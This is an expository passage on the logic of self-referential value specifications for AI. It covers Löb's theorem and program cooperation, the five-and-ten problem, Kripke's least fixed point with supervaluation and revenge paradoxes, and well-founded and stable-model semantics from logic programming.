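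Neither knowledge nor belief is a good guard for self-reference. The paradox of the Knower showed this for knowledge. For belief, *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) shows that the standard logic satisfies all the conditions for Löb's theorem once an agent can reason about self-referring sentences. The logic also assumes that the agent's beliefs are consistent, and together with Löb's theorem this implies that the agent believes a contradiction. Provability in PA avoids this problem because the axioms of PA include neither its own consistency nor the claim that everything it proves is true.

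### Programs that read each other's source code

Guarded loops are useful in game theory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's source code. If each simulates the other before it decides, neither ever finishes. A program could instead cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then it would defect against a program that behaves identically and differs in one line of code.

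Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, had the programs look for proofs instead. Their FairBot cooperates iff PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, we can write A for "the first cooperates" and B for "the second cooperates", which gives

A iff □B, and B iff □A.

Without the provability boxes, this would be a truth-teller loop with two solutions, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. With the boxes, PA proves that if "A and B" is provable, then A and B both hold. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves "A and B", so the FairBots cooperate. The two FairBots need not share a programming language, and their proof systems may differ to some extent. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

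The outcome is good here because FairBot looks for proofs of cooperation. If a program instead defects iff PA proves that its opponent will defect, the same argument, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", shows that two copies of it defect against each other. The guard makes the solution unique, but whether that solution is desirable depends on which statement the programmer chooses to guard.

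FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although defecting would give it a higher payoff. PrudentBot, also built by Barasz and colleagues, adds the condition that its opponent must provably defect against DefectBot, which always defects. PrudentBot checks this condition using PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. It needs the axiom because FairBot defects against DefectBot only if PA doesn't prove that DefectBot cooperates, and PA alone can't rule out that it is inconsistent and proves everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the unconditional cooperator.

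Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited memory and processing speed, so this kind of cooperation does not require an infinite search. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the FairBot argument to show that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium between programs that read each other's code. The setting remains artificial. Barasz and colleagues note that it assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and that the proof searches may be intractably long. They also found no program that does best against every opponent, since for any program one can write an opponent that punishes it.

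### What the guard changes

Using provability to repair a value specification has the obvious drawback of changing what it specifies. The liar clause was meant to make c good exactly when it is *not good*, a condition that cannot be met. The guarded clause makes c good exactly when PA cannot *prove* it good, which can be met.

The position of □ matters as well. "Good(c) iff not □Good(c)" makes c good, but "Good(c) iff □(not Good(c))" makes it not good, since the right-hand side is true at level 0 and false from then on. Both are plausible ways to guard the liar clause, and the author's wording gives no reason to prefer either. Clause (g) has the same ambiguity. If it is guarded as "□Good(c) or not □Good(c)", g is good, because that condition always holds. If it is guarded as "□Good(c) or □(not Good(c))", g is not good, because PA can prove neither Good(c) nor not Good(c).

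Guarding may also give the wrong result for harmless clauses. The guarded form of (b) is "Good(b) iff □Good(a)", and a is good because the bridge will carry the load. PA has no axioms about bridges, so it cannot prove that a is good, and b comes out not good. Option f loses its support from a in the same way. The designers could add the relevant facts to the theory as axioms, but they would need to know those facts before they could say what counts as provable. They could also leave mentions unguarded where no loop passes through them, which the theorem allows, but somebody would have to trace every loop in the file.

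An AI that chooses only what PA proves to be good will never choose c, even though c is good. If it also assumes that PA is consistent, it can prove that c is good, and it may then choose c only because PA cannot prove this. Redefining □ as "provable in the AI's own theory" recreates the original problem for that stronger theory.

The theorem is also limited to clauses built from "and", "or", "not", "if" and □, so it doesn't cover clauses that generalise over all options or all answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the straightforward extension of GL to such statements lacks the fixed-point property. An author can spell out every case for a short list of options, but QACI's sums over universes and answers would need a stronger result.

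### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It should take the ten. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a program that knows its own source code, reasons without error and takes the five. The program searches for a proof of the following statement, S:

If I take the five, I get $5, and if I take the ten, I get $0.

If it finds a proof, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. The statement looks absurd, but the program will find a proof if it searches for long enough:

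1. Suppose S is provable. The program finds the proof and takes the five.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. It does not take the ten, so "if I take the ten, I get $0" is true merely because its first half is false.
4. Both halves hold, so if S is provable, then S is true.
5. The program's proof system can carry out steps 1 to 4, because it has the source code. By Löb's theorem, it proves S.
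6. The program finds this proof and takes the five.

Every line is valid, and none of the conclusions is false. If S had no proof, the program would take the ten and get $10, and S would be false. So S is true iff it is provable, which makes it a guarded truth-teller like clause (d). It has exactly one solution, in which the agent gets $5 instead of $10.

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that such a program does not try to maximise anything, since its programmer has told it to look for one arbitrary statement. The objection is fair to this example. A program that instead accepts any proof of what both actions are worth, and tries short proofs first, takes the ten, because the genuine proof is very short. But genuine proofs get longer as the world gets more complicated. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Vladimir Slepnev imagines a long calculation that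 must finish before the better action pays out. The genuine proof has to follow the calculation, while the spurious one can ignore it and stays about as short as before. A program that tries short proofs first can then find the spurious proof first and take the wrong action.

Vladimir Nesov suggested a remedy known as "playing chicken with the universe". Before the agent compares actions, it searches for a proof that it will not take a particular action. If it finds one, it takes that action at once. A sound proof system cannot prove a statement that the agent would then make false, so the agent can never prove that it won't take the ten, which step 3 requires.

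In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) studied simple agents that know in what order they search for proofs, and showed that essentially only this strategy guarantees the best action. He still found it unsatisfying, because the agent deliberately sabotages its knowledge of itself and it is unclear whether it would keep the rule if it could edit its own code. Uncertainty does not remove the problem either. An agent that is 95% sure of its situation can go wrong within that 95%, and *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* finds the same kind of failure in agents that use probabilities instead of proofs.

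Some ways of choosing avoid the trap. Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, traces it to the comparison between actions. If an agent needs only to prove "if I take this action, I reach the goal" before acting, it then takes that action, so the conditional cannot be true merely because its first half is false. This favours specifying values with a predicate Good(x), where any provably good option is acceptable, over a Score that the AI has to maximise. The advantage disappears if the AI departs from a default, such as doing nothing, only when it can prove that another option is better. It must then prove something about the default as well, and a self-supporting proof can make the default look worse than it is.

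## Kripke's least fixed point and clauses without a value

Levels stop authors from writing certain clauses, and guards change what the guarded clauses mean. Kripke's 1975 theory leaves each clause as its author wrote it, but does not require every clause to have a value. An evaluator starts with the verdicts that the facts support, adds the verdicts that those support, and continues until it can add no more. Any clause that still has no verdict is left without a value.

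Kripke introduces the idea with someone who is learning the word "true". The learner's only instruction is to call a sentence true exactly when they would assert it, and to deny that it is true exactly when they would deny it. At first this doesn't help with sentences that contain "true". But the learner will assert "snow is white", and so will call it true. If a newspaper has printed that sentence, the learner can then assert "some sentence in that newspaper is true", call that statement true as well, and so on. The learner never reaches a verdict on the truth-teller in this way.

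### Starting with no verdicts

A *partial valuation* counts some options as good and some as not good, and may leave others without a value. Kripke's procedure builds one in stages:

1. At stage 0, no option has a value.
2. Work out the right-hand side of every clause from the facts and the values at the current stage. If it is true, the option is good at the next stage, and if it is false, the option is not good. If it has no value, neither does the option.
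3. Repeat step 2. If infinitely many stages have gone by and there is still work to do, gather all their values into a *limit stage* and continue from there.
4. Stop when a stage comes back unchanged.

Step 2 needs rules for sentences whose parts may lack a value. Kripke mainly uses the *strong Kleene* rules, named after the logician Stephen Kleene. "Not A" has the opposite value to A, or none if A has none. "A or B" is true if at least one part is true, even if the other has no value, and false if both parts are false. "A and B" is false if at least one part is false, even if the other has no value, and true if both parts are true. In all other cases, "A or B" and "A and B" have no value. "If A, then B" means "not A, or B". "Every" is treated as an "and" over all instances, and "some" as an "or" over all instances.

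With the test clauses, the first round makes a good, because p is true. The second makes b and f good, because the verdict on a settles both. The third changes nothing, so the process stops with c, d, e and g lacking values. Clause (e) amounts to "not Good(e), or q", and since q is false and Good(e) has no value, e doesn't get one either. If q were true, e would be good at stage 1, but then q's truth would make e good, rather than e's goodness establishing q. The contributor who used a Curry clause to get option z approved can no longer do so, because neither e nor z ever gets a value.

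Moh's doubled conditional, which Łukasiewicz's logic could not handle, causes no trouble here. A strong Kleene conditional has no value when neither of its parts has one, so clause (h) has no value. Kripke was "amazed" to hear people compare his use of Kleene's rules to proposals for extra truth values. He held that "undefined" marks the absence of a value and that the construction uses ordinary classical mathematics.

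Limit stages matter only for infinite lists. Suppose x₀ is good iff p, each later xₙ is good iff the one before it is good, and y is good iff every xₙ is good. Then x₀ becomes good at stage 1, x₁ at stage 2, and so on, but y has no value at any finite stage. The first limit stage, ω, collects the verdicts on all the xₙ, and y becomes good at stage ω + 1. *Minimising Disquotational Truth* (2026) covers ordinary and limit stages with one formula,

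I_β = Φ(the union of all I_α with α < β),

where Φ(X) is the set of sentences that come out true when "true" applies to exactly the sentences in X, apart from those whose negations are in X, of which "true" is false.

### Verdicts only accumulate

One valuation *extends* another if it keeps all of the other's values and possibly adds more. An evaluation rule is *monotone* if extending the input always extends the output. The rest of the construction follows from monotonicity.

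1. The strong Kleene rules are monotone. They give a compound sentence a value only when the values already present are enough to fix it. If "A or B" is true because A is true, a new value for B makes no difference. The other rules work the same way, so the point holds for sentences of any length.
2. Stage 1 extends stage 0, which has no values to lose.
3. If stage n + 1 extends stage n, apply the clauses to both. By monotonicity, stage n + 2 extends stage n + 1. So no finite stage withdraws a verdict.
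4. A limit stage combines stages that never conflict, since the later of any two extends the earlier. Each of its verdicts came from applying the clauses to some earlier stage. The limit extends that stage, so applying the clauses to the limit gives the same verdict again.
5. The process stops. Every round before the end adds a verdict, and the options eventually run out. The valuation at the end is a fixed point, because the clauses return it unchanged.
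6. It is the *least* fixed point. Take any fixed point F. F extends stage 0. If F extends some stage, then applying the clauses to F gives something that extends the next stage, and what it gives is F. The same goes for limit stages, so F extends the final one.

Fitting (1986) gives the general reason for step 5 in *Notes on the Mathematical Aspects of Kripke's Theory of Truth*. The stages have labels called ordinals, which continue the whole numbers past infinity. If the process never stopped, every ordinal would have a different valuation, but there are more ordinals than possible valuations. *The Central Theorems of Kripke's Theory of Truth*, a set of course notes, defines the least fixed point without stages, as the smallest set of sentences that meets twelve conditions, such as containing "P and Q" whenever it contains both P and Q.

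Step 6 implies that a verdict in the least fixed point holds in every fixed point, so it involves no arbitrary choice. The least fixed point also let Kripke define "grounded" exactly. A sentence is grounded if and only if it has a value in the least fixed point, and its level is the first stage at which it has one.

Levels now depend on the facts, so nobody has to choose them in advance. Team A's audit and team B's option of adopting everything team A proposes form a liar loop only on soft ground. On firm ground, the audit gets its verdict first, and that verdict settles team B's option at the next stage. On soft ground, both clauses remain without a value. The evaluator runs the same procedure in both cases, and the reviewer doesn't need to reject either clause.

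A similar treatment works for the QACI answer that mentions Score if the evaluator keeps a lower and an upper bound for each score. If the other answers contribute 0.6 for some action, this answer can add at most 0.1, so Score lies between 0.6 and 0.7. Since Score is not below 0.5, the answer gives 0, and Score is 0.6. If the other answers contribute 0.45, the bounds are 0.45 and 0.55. These lie on either side of the 0.5 threshold, and no further calculation narrows them.

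### Three ways to compute with gaps

Kripke's proof works for any monotone way of handling gaps, and he declined to recommend one. The main alternatives give different verdicts on the test clauses:

| Clause | Weak Kleene | Strong Kleene | Supervaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Good(a) iff p | good | good | good |
| (b) Good(b) iff Good(a) | good | good | good |
| (c) liar | gap | gap | gap |
| (d) truth-teller | gap | gap | gap |
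| (e) Curry, q false | gap | gap | gap |
| (f) Good(a) or Good(c) | gap | good | good |
| (g) Good(c) or not Good(c) | gap | gap | good |

Under the *weak Kleene* rules, a compound sentence has no value if any of its parts has none. Similarly, a program that must finish evaluating both halves of an "or" before combining them hangs whenever either half does. Option f loses its value even though a alone is enough to support it. In a large specification, one liar clause anywhere in the file would leave "the plan is good iff at least one option in the file is good" without a value. Kripke was inclined to find this approach "excessively cumbersome".

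In strong Kleene logic, a missing value spreads to fewer clauses, but the logic is poor for reasoning. Even "every true sentence is true" has no value, according to the course notes, because it covers the liar sentence. An author might write, as a sanity check, that a release is good iff no option is both good and not good. The liar clause leaves this check without a value. *Field's Logic of Truth*, a review of a later book on the subject, quotes the logician Solomon Feferman's complaint that in strong Kleene logic "nothing like sustained ordinary reasoning can be carried on".

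*Supervaluation*, which Kripke took from Bas van Fraassen, removes this difficulty. The evaluator considers every way of filling the gaps with "good" and "not good", and works out each right-hand side by ordinary two-valued logic. An option is good if its right-hand side is true under every filling and not good if it is false under every filling. Otherwise the gap remains. The fillings do not have to satisfy the clauses, and no filling could satisfy the clause for c. This rule is also monotone, since settling more options leaves fewer fillings, and the remaining ones still agree wherever all of them did.

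Option g is good at stage 1, because "Good(c) or not Good(c)" is true whether a filling counts c as good or not. All other laws of classical logic hold for the same reason, so the sanity check passes. Fitting proved that the least fixed point under supervaluation extends the one under strong Kleene, so a designer who switches from strong Kleene to supervaluation loses no verdicts.

A drawback is that "A or B" can be true when neither A nor B is. Designers can make this more pronounced by restricting the fillings. If they admit only fillings in which exactly one of "publish the report" and "withhold the report" is good, the evaluator may count "one of the two is good" as true while neither option has a value, which doesn't help an AI choose between them. *Axiomatic theories of supervaluational truth* (2024) lists three schemes that logicians commonly use. Speranski (2017) defines them in *Notes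 on the computational aspects of Kripke's theory of truth*: the first admits any filling that respects the verdicts so far, the second requires that no sentence be true together with its negation, and the third also requires that either the sentence or its negation be true.

A restriction can also leave no admissible filling, as happens if other clauses make both publishing and withholding good. Every claim and its negation are then true under all admissible fillings, because there are none. *Supervaluation-Style Truth Revisited* (2025) therefore requires a guarantee that at least one admissible filling exists at every stage. *Supervaluations, truth, and intuitionistic logic* (2025) instead weakens the logic used for the fillings to one that does not assume excluded middle. This may suit mathematicians who reject that law, but it removes the reason for counting g as good.

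### Larger fixed points

The least fixed point gives no value to either the liar (c) or the truth-teller (d), although they fail for different reasons. The other fixed points show the difference. If the strong Kleene procedure starts with d already good instead of with no values at all, clause (d) returns this verdict at every stage, so the process ends in a fixed point in which d is good. Starting with d not good likewise leads to a fixed point in which d is not good. No fixed point makes c good or not good, because its clause reverses either verdict.

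Kripke calls a sentence *paradoxical* if it has no value in any fixed point. By this definition c and e are paradoxical and d is merely ungrounded. Under strong Kleene, g is paradoxical too, since it can have a value only if c does. The seven test clauses have exactly three strong Kleene fixed points, which differ only in whether d is good, not good or without a value.

There is no largest fixed point, because one that makes d good and one that makes d not good have no common extension. But some ungrounded clauses do favour one verdict. Kripke's example is a sentence that says "either this sentence or its negation is true". As a clause, it becomes

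(i) Good(i) iff (Good(i) or not Good(i)).

Under the strong Kleene scheme, i can be good or have no value, but it cannot be not good, because the right-hand side of its clause would then be true. A fixed point is *intrinsic* if none of its values conflicts with a value in any other fixed point. There is a largest intrinsic fixed point, which makes i good and leaves d without a value. Kripke regards it as the largest interpretation that makes no arbitrary choices.

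Checking options one at a time would not be enough to find it. Consider

(j) Good(j) iff (Good(d) or not Good(d)).

No fixed point makes j not good, and a fixed point makes j good exactly when it gives d a value. Either value for d conflicts with some other fixed point, so the largest intrinsic fixed point leaves d, and therefore j, without a value.

Fitting's way of reaching it from above shows how this happens. The method starts with the *maximal* fixed points, to which no further values can be added. Clauses (d), (i) and (j) have two, one with d good and one with d not good, and both make i and j good. The next step keeps only the values they share, so d has no value and i and j remain good. The clauses are then applied repeatedly. In the first round j loses its value because d no longer supports it, while i supports itself and stays good. Fitting compares this to forgetting, and the climb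 to the least fixed point to learning.

The larger fixed points of a value specification fill gaps, which makes them appealing, but each verdict they add depends on itself, directly or through a loop. This includes the verdict on i, whose only advantage over the verdict on d is that the opposite verdict would be inconsistent.

### Revenge

Many philosophers doubt that gaps solve the problem at all. Suppose an author writes

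(m) Good(m) iff the evaluation rule does not assign "good" to m.

As with the earlier text about its own evaluator, no outcome is consistent, since even a gap would make the right-hand side true. Philosophers call this *revenge*. Simmons's *Revenge and Context* calls the simplest kind "direct revenge", in which the same sentence is still paradoxical after the attempt to treat it.

Kripke's construction stays consistent because its language cannot express clause (m). It can express "not Good(m)", but that has no truth value whenever Good(m) has none. The phrase "does not assign" is not monotone. If the language allowed it, m would become good at stage 1, because the rule has assigned nothing at stage 0, and would lose that verdict at stage 2, so step 3 of the proof would fail.

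The restriction excludes useful clauses along with paradoxical ones. For example, a cautious author might want postponing a launch to be good iff the launch has not received the verdict "good", so that a missing verdict favours waiting. The closest clause the language allows is "postponing is good iff the launch is not good". If "the launch is good" has no truth value, "postponing is good" has none either, so this clause does not favour waiting when the verdict is missing.

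Kripke *closes off* the completed fixed point by counting every option without a value as not good. Clauses about missing verdicts can then refer to the finished result, and the clause about postponing works. But the closed-off verdicts no longer fit all the original clauses. Option c now counts as not good, although its clause makes it good if it counts as not good. Clauses that refer to the finished result also need a second predicate with its own verdicts, so the "ghost of the Tarski hierarchy" remains, as Kripke admitted. An author can then write a new version of (m) about the second predicate's verdicts.

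*Field's Logic of Truth* finds a "disturbing sense" in which Kripke's theory refutes itself. One of the theory's main motivations is the thought that the liar sentence is neither true nor false. Logicians can prove this about the construction from outside the language, but inside the language the claim itself has no truth value, so it is not true by the theory's own standard.

The philosopher Hartry Field offered a more ambitious reply in his book *Saving Truth from Paradox* (2008). Field keeps the strong Kleene rules for "not", "and" and "or" but adds a new conditional. It makes "if A, then A" hold for every A, even one with a gap, and so each clause can hold as an equivalence, including the liar clause. From the conditional he defines

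determinately A: A, and not (if A, then not A).

Clause (c) implies "if Good(c), then not Good(c)", so the second half of the definition fails and c is not determinately good. By the same reasoning, it is not determinately not good. An author can now state this defect within the language. The cautious author can write "postponing is good iff the launch is not determinately good", which makes postponing good if the launch's own clause is a liar sentence.

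One objection uses the clause "Good(m) iff m is not determinately good". Field answers that this m is not *determinately determinately* good. A clause that uses the doubled operator requires a tripled one, and so on past every finite number. No single operator covers all the cases. This is still a hierarchy, but it consists of operators that authors can define in one language rather than of separate languages.

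The original clause (m) concerns the values that the mathematical construction assigns, which Field addresses separately. He treats the construction as a tool for proving that the rules for "true" do no harm when added to ordinary mathematics. On this view, nobody should assume that the sentences with the top value are exactly the true ones, so a paradox about top values is not a paradox about truth. Rossi (2019) argues that calling the construction a mere tool does not answer revenge arguments based on it. In *Generalized Revenge*, Murzi and Rossi (2019) present a new paradox that they think none of the main theories with weakened logics can block.

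Field's answer helps little with a value specification, even if it works for the word "true". The AI acts on the values that its evaluation rule assigns. Whether the rule has assigned "good" to an option therefore affects what the AI does, and authors have good reasons to write clauses about it.

### The cost of computing the least fixed point

For a finite file of clauses built from known facts with "not", "and", "or" and "if", the strong Kleene procedure is fast. Each round before the last adds at least one verdict, so n clauses need at most n + 1 rounds, and a thousand clauses need at most about a million clause evaluations. Supervaluation can take much longer, because a clause that mentions fifty options with gaps has about 10¹⁵ fillings. An evaluator can often find a shortcut, but no known method is fast in every case.

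In a rich language, where every sentence of arithmetic with the added predicate can serve as a clause, the least fixed point lies far beyond what any program can compute. Logicians classify such sets by the formulas that define them. A set of whole numbers is *Π¹₁* if it can be defined by a formula that begins "for every set X of whole numbers" and then quantifies only over numbers. It is *Π¹₂* if the formula begins "for every set X there is a set Y" instead. A set is *complete* for one of these classes if it belongs to the class and, for any other set in the class, a program can translate every question about membership in that other set into a question about membership in the complete set.

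According to Speranski, John Burgess proved in *The Truth Is Never Simple* (1986) that the least fixed point is Π¹₁-complete under strong Kleene and certain supervaluation schemes. Even a machine with access to every truth of ordinary arithmetic could not decide such a set, so the halting oracle that one commenter wanted to add to Christiano's proposal would not be enough. Some of the other sets Burgess's paper considers, including ones from revision theory, reach Π¹₂.

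The difficulty arises at different points under different rules. Under supervaluation, evaluating a sentence means checking all fillings, and a filling is a set of sentences, so the first stage is already as hard as any Π¹₁ set. Under strong Kleene, each stage before the end is simpler, and the full difficulty comes from combining the stages, which run up to the first ordinal that no program can describe. Under weak Kleene, the answer depends on which code numbers the designers give to sentences, as James Cain and Zlatan Damnjanovic showed in 1991. This is awkward because the choice of numbering should not affect the answer.

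Field's conditional increases the complexity, because the set of valid sentences in his logic is Π¹₂-complete. Some conditionals do not, however. *Adequate conditionals and Kripke's theory of truth* (2024) adds one to Kripke's construction and finds that the least fixed point is still Π¹₁-complete, provided that the ingredients of the construction are definable in arithmetic.

An AI with a rich specification can therefore only approximate the least fixed point, and in general it cannot tell a gap from a value that it has not found yet. A single line with a variable is enough to show this. Let P be any computer program, and for every whole number n let

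Good(xₙ) iff (P has halted by step n, or Good(xₙ₊₁)).

If P halts at step 1,000, then x₁₀₀₀ is good at stage 1, x₉₉₉ at stage 2, and x₀ at stage 1,001. If P never halts, each clause refers to the next without end, and x₀ has a gap. A method that could always distinguish the two cases would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible for any program. The AI can still recognise particular gaps. A short proof shows that c has one, and for some programs P it is easy to prove that P never halts. But a long search that has found no verdict on x₀ does not show that x₀ has a gap.

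The AI's evaluator may even miss a verdict because the clause refers to the evaluator itself. Suppose an option is good iff the AI's own evaluator program never outputs "good" for it. Unlike clause (m), this clause concerns a particular program rather than the ideal rule. Whether a program ever produces a given output is an ordinary mathematical fact, so Kripke's rule gives the option a value at stage 1. By the earlier argument about evaluators, if the program outputs only correct verdicts, the option is good but the program never outputs "good" for it.

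## Reading clauses as rules in logic programs

Computer scientists faced the same difficulty in databases and programming languages such as Prolog, where rules may contain "not", and their solutions run on ordinary computers. In a *logic program*, a clause becomes one or more rules, each of which can make its option good but cannot make it not good. An option that the rules do not support is not good by default, without a separate clause. This default is called the *closed-world assumption*. People read a railway timetable the same way when they conclude that there is no train at noon because none is listed.

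This reading suits many ordinary definitions better than "if and only if" does. *Negation in Datalog*, a textbook chapter on a rule language for databases, uses the example of connections in a network. Point A connects to point B if A has a direct link to B, or to a third point that connects to B. Suppose two villages have a road to each other and no other roads. If we read the definition as an equivalence, each village connects to the capital if and only if the other does, so both could connect to it without contradiction. If we read it as a set of rules, neither village connects to the capital, which is the right answer. Clause (d) is the same kind of loop with one member. Reading it as a rule makes d not good, whereas Kripke's least fixed point leaves d without a value.

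### Mentions inside and outside "not"

Write "a ← p" for "a is good if p". The test clauses become:

| Clause | Rules |
|---|---|
| (a) | a ← p |
| (b) | b ← a |
| (c) | c ← not c |
| (d) | d ← d |
| (e) | e ← not e; e ← q |
| (f) | f ← a; f ← c |
| (g) | g ← c; g ← not c |

An option with two rules needs only one of them to apply. Clause (e) has two because its conditional amounts to an "or".

If no rule contains "not", an evaluator can start from the facts and apply the rules until nothing new appears. If a rule does contain "not", it may make one option good because another is not yet good, and the other may become good later. *Negation in Datalog* gives the example of the rules u ← u, u ← not u, v ← v and v ← not u. At the start neither option is good, so both "not u" rules apply and both options become good. After that, u ← u and v ← v keep them good, even though the only reason for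 v, other than v itself, was that u was not good.

In 1988, Gelfond and Lifschitz, in *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming*, proposed handling the two kinds of mention separately. The evaluator guesses a set M of good options and uses the guess only to settle the mentions inside "not":

1. Delete every rule that contains "not x" for some x in M, since that condition fails.
2. Delete the remaining "not" conditions from the other rules, since they hold.
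3. The result, called the *reduct*, contains no "not". Derive everything that follows from it, starting from the facts.

Γ(M) denotes the set of options derived in step 3. Option d is never in Γ(M), even if M contains it, because the guess does not affect the mention of d in d ← d.

### The well-founded semantics

A larger guess makes more "not" conditions fail, so it leaves fewer rules and a smaller Γ(M). If M has too few options, Γ(M) has too many, and the other way round. The *well-founded semantics* exploits this. Lonc and Truszczyński, in *On the problem of computing the well-founded semantics*, credit the semantics to a 1991 paper by Allen Van Gelder, Kenneth Ross and John Schlipf, and the method of computing it to Van Gelder's earlier work. The evaluator starts with the empty set and applies Γ over and over. For the test clauses this gives:

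| Set | Members |
|---|---|
| M₀ | none |
| M₁ = Γ(M₀) | a, b, c, e, f, g |
| M₂ = Γ(M₁) | a, b, f |
| M₃ = Γ(M₂) | a, b, c, e, f, g |
| M₄ = Γ(M₃) | a, b, f |

The even-numbered sets can only grow and the odd-numbered ones can only shrink, so in a finite file both eventually stop changing. Options in the final small set are good, and options outside the final large set are not good. The rest stay *open*, this semantics' version of a gap. Here a, b and f are good, d is not good, and c, e and g are open.

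An open verdict can be exactly right. *Negation in Datalog* describes a game in which two players take turns to move a piece, and a player who cannot move loses. A position x is winning if it has a move to some y that is not winning for the opponent:

win(x) ← there is a move from x to y, and not win(y).

The chapter's board has a ring of moves from a to b, b to c and c back to a. A player can also move from a to d, from d to e or f, and from f to g. There are no moves from e or g. The well-founded semantics makes d and f winning and e and g not winning, and leaves a, b and c undecided. From a, b or c, neither player can force a win, because the other can keep going round the ring forever.

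If no loop of mentions in a file passes through a "not", the evaluator can settle every option. It sorts the options into layers and finishes each layer before a higher one applies "not" to it. Database researchers call such files *stratified*. Stratification resembles Tarski's levels, but it allows loops without "not", such as the truth-teller, and a program can quickly check a file for it. An early database system called NAIL! accepted only stratified programs. The well-founded semantics gives stratified files the same verdicts as the layer-by-layer method.

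### Stable models

A *stable model* is a guess M that Γ maps to itself, so that Γ(M) = M. Gelfond and Lifschitz use a phrase from earlier work on reasoning about belief to describe stable models as "possible sets of beliefs that a rational agent might hold" given the rules. Lifschitz recounts in *From Felicitous Models to Answer Set Programming* that the philosopher Kit Fine reached the idea independently and called them "felicitous models".

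Without the rules for c and e, the test file has one stable model, in which a, b, f and g are good. Option c has no support, so it is not good, and the rule g ← not c makes g good. If we put c ← not c back, no stable model exists. If we guess that c is good, the only rule for c is deleted and c cannot be derived. If we guess that c is not good, the rule makes c good. Clause (e) has the same effect when q is false. One liar clause therefore removes the verdict on every option in the file, including a, which depends only on whether the bridge will carry the load.

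The opposite trouble arises from the pair

x ← not y, and y ← not x.

This program has two stable models, one in which only x is good and one in which only y is. The well-founded semantics leaves it undefined whether either is good. Gelfond and Lifschitz's semantics defines a program's meaning only when there is exactly one stable model, and they thought it "hardly possible" to select one in such symmetric cases. The rules don't distinguish x from y, so a tie-break has to come from outside them.

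Both problems occur in the game. On the board above, a wins iff b does not, b wins iff c does not, and c wins iff a does not. These three reversals form a liar loop, so there is no stable model, and even the obvious verdicts on d and f are lost. Baumgartner, in *The Well-Founded Model*, uses a board with moves between a and b in both directions and a separate move from c to d. This board has two stable models. Position c is winning in both, but a is winning only in one and b only in the other, although optimal play from either a or b never ends.

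For other purposes, several stable models are welcome. In *answer set programming*, people describe a problem with rules so that each stable model is a solution, as *Answer Set Programming A Primer* (2026) explains. For example, a school can write rules for its timetable and accept any stable model that the software finds. Rules that allow two targets for an AI are more worrying than rules that allow two timetables.

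The verdicts shared by all stable models are more useful here, and they can include some that the well-founded semantics doesn't give. If we add the rules w ← x and w ← y to the pair, where w might be booking a hall that either event would need, both stable models make w good. The well-founded semantics leaves w open because neither x nor y has a verdict. Every stable model also agrees with every well-founded verdict. Any stable model M contains M₀, so Γ(M), which is M itself, lies inside M₁. M therefore contains M₂, and so on. If there are no stable models, though, every verdict and its opposite count as shared.

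The trick of the contributor who wants option z also works again under stable models. Suppose the file contains z ← not y and y ← not z, so that either option could be the good one. The contributor adds the Curry clause with "Good(z)" as q, which gives e ← not e and e ← z. If z is not good, these two rules act as a liar clause and there is no stable model. The only stable model therefore makes both z and e good. Programmers deliberately use rules like these to exclude unwanted solutions. The trick fails under the well-founded semantics, which leaves z, y and e undecided.

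### Deriving the rival semantics from one operator

*Approximation fixpoint theory* relates these methods to Kripke's. Marc Denecker, Victor Marek and Mirosław Truszczyński developed it in 2000 by abstracting from Fitting's work, which had extended both Kripke's approach and the well-founded one to a broad family of logics.

Let O be the operation that takes a set of options, treats exactly those as good, and returns the options whose right-hand sides are then true. The fixed points of O are the two-valued assignments that fit every clause. O is not monotone if the clauses contain "not", and it may have no fixed point. The theory therefore works with pairs (L, U), where L contains the options that are definitely good and U those that may still be good. An *approximator* A turns each pair into a new pair and has to meet two conditions:

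- A tighter pair never leads to a looser result.
- If L and U are the same set, both parts of the result are O(L).

The strong Kleene rules supply one such approximator. Write A₁(L, U) for its new lower bound and A₂(L, U) for its new upper bound. The semantics then differ only in how they use A:

- *Kripke's least fixed point*: start with L empty and U containing every option, and apply A until the pair stops changing.
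- *Well-founded semantics*: start with the same pair. In each round, replace L by the least set X such that X = A₁(X, U), and U by the least set Y such that Y = A₂(L, Y).
- *Stable models*: find a set M that is itself the least set X such that X = A₁(X, M).

Kripke's procedure and the well-founded procedure disagree about the truth-teller, "Good(d) iff Good(d)", because they compute the upper bound U differently. In Kripke's procedure, U contains d at the start, and the clause keeps it there. The well-founded procedure builds U afresh from below, so d never enters it.

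Approximators other than Kleene's are possible. Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński proved in *Ultimate approximations in nonmonotonic knowledge representation systems* that every O has a most precise approximator, which they call *ultimate*. It applies O to every set of options between L and U. Options that appear in all the results form the new L, and options that appear in at least one form the new U. Using this approximator in Kripke's procedure amounts to supervaluation with no restriction on the fillings. The well-founded procedure makes g good when it uses the ultimate approximator, as supervaluation does.

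| Clause | Kripke, strong Kleene | Well-founded | Ultimate well-founded |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a), (b), (f) | good | good | good |
| (c), (e) | gap | open | open |
| (d) | gap | not good | not good |
| (g) | gap | open | good |

Even in the ultimate version, a file that contains the liar clause (c) has no stable models, because every stable model is a fixed point of O and O has no fixed points for such a file.

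The ultimate semantics removes a dependence on wording. Denecker and colleagues compare a program with the rules i ← i and i ← not i to one with a single rule that makes i good unconditionally. The first program is clause (i) from the discussion of Kripke's larger fixed points. Both programs make i good under every two-valued assignment, so they have the same O. Yet the standard well-founded semantics leaves i open in the first program and makes it good in the second. The ultimate semantics depends only on O and makes i good in both. It also settles the earlier example with u and v, making u good and then v not good.

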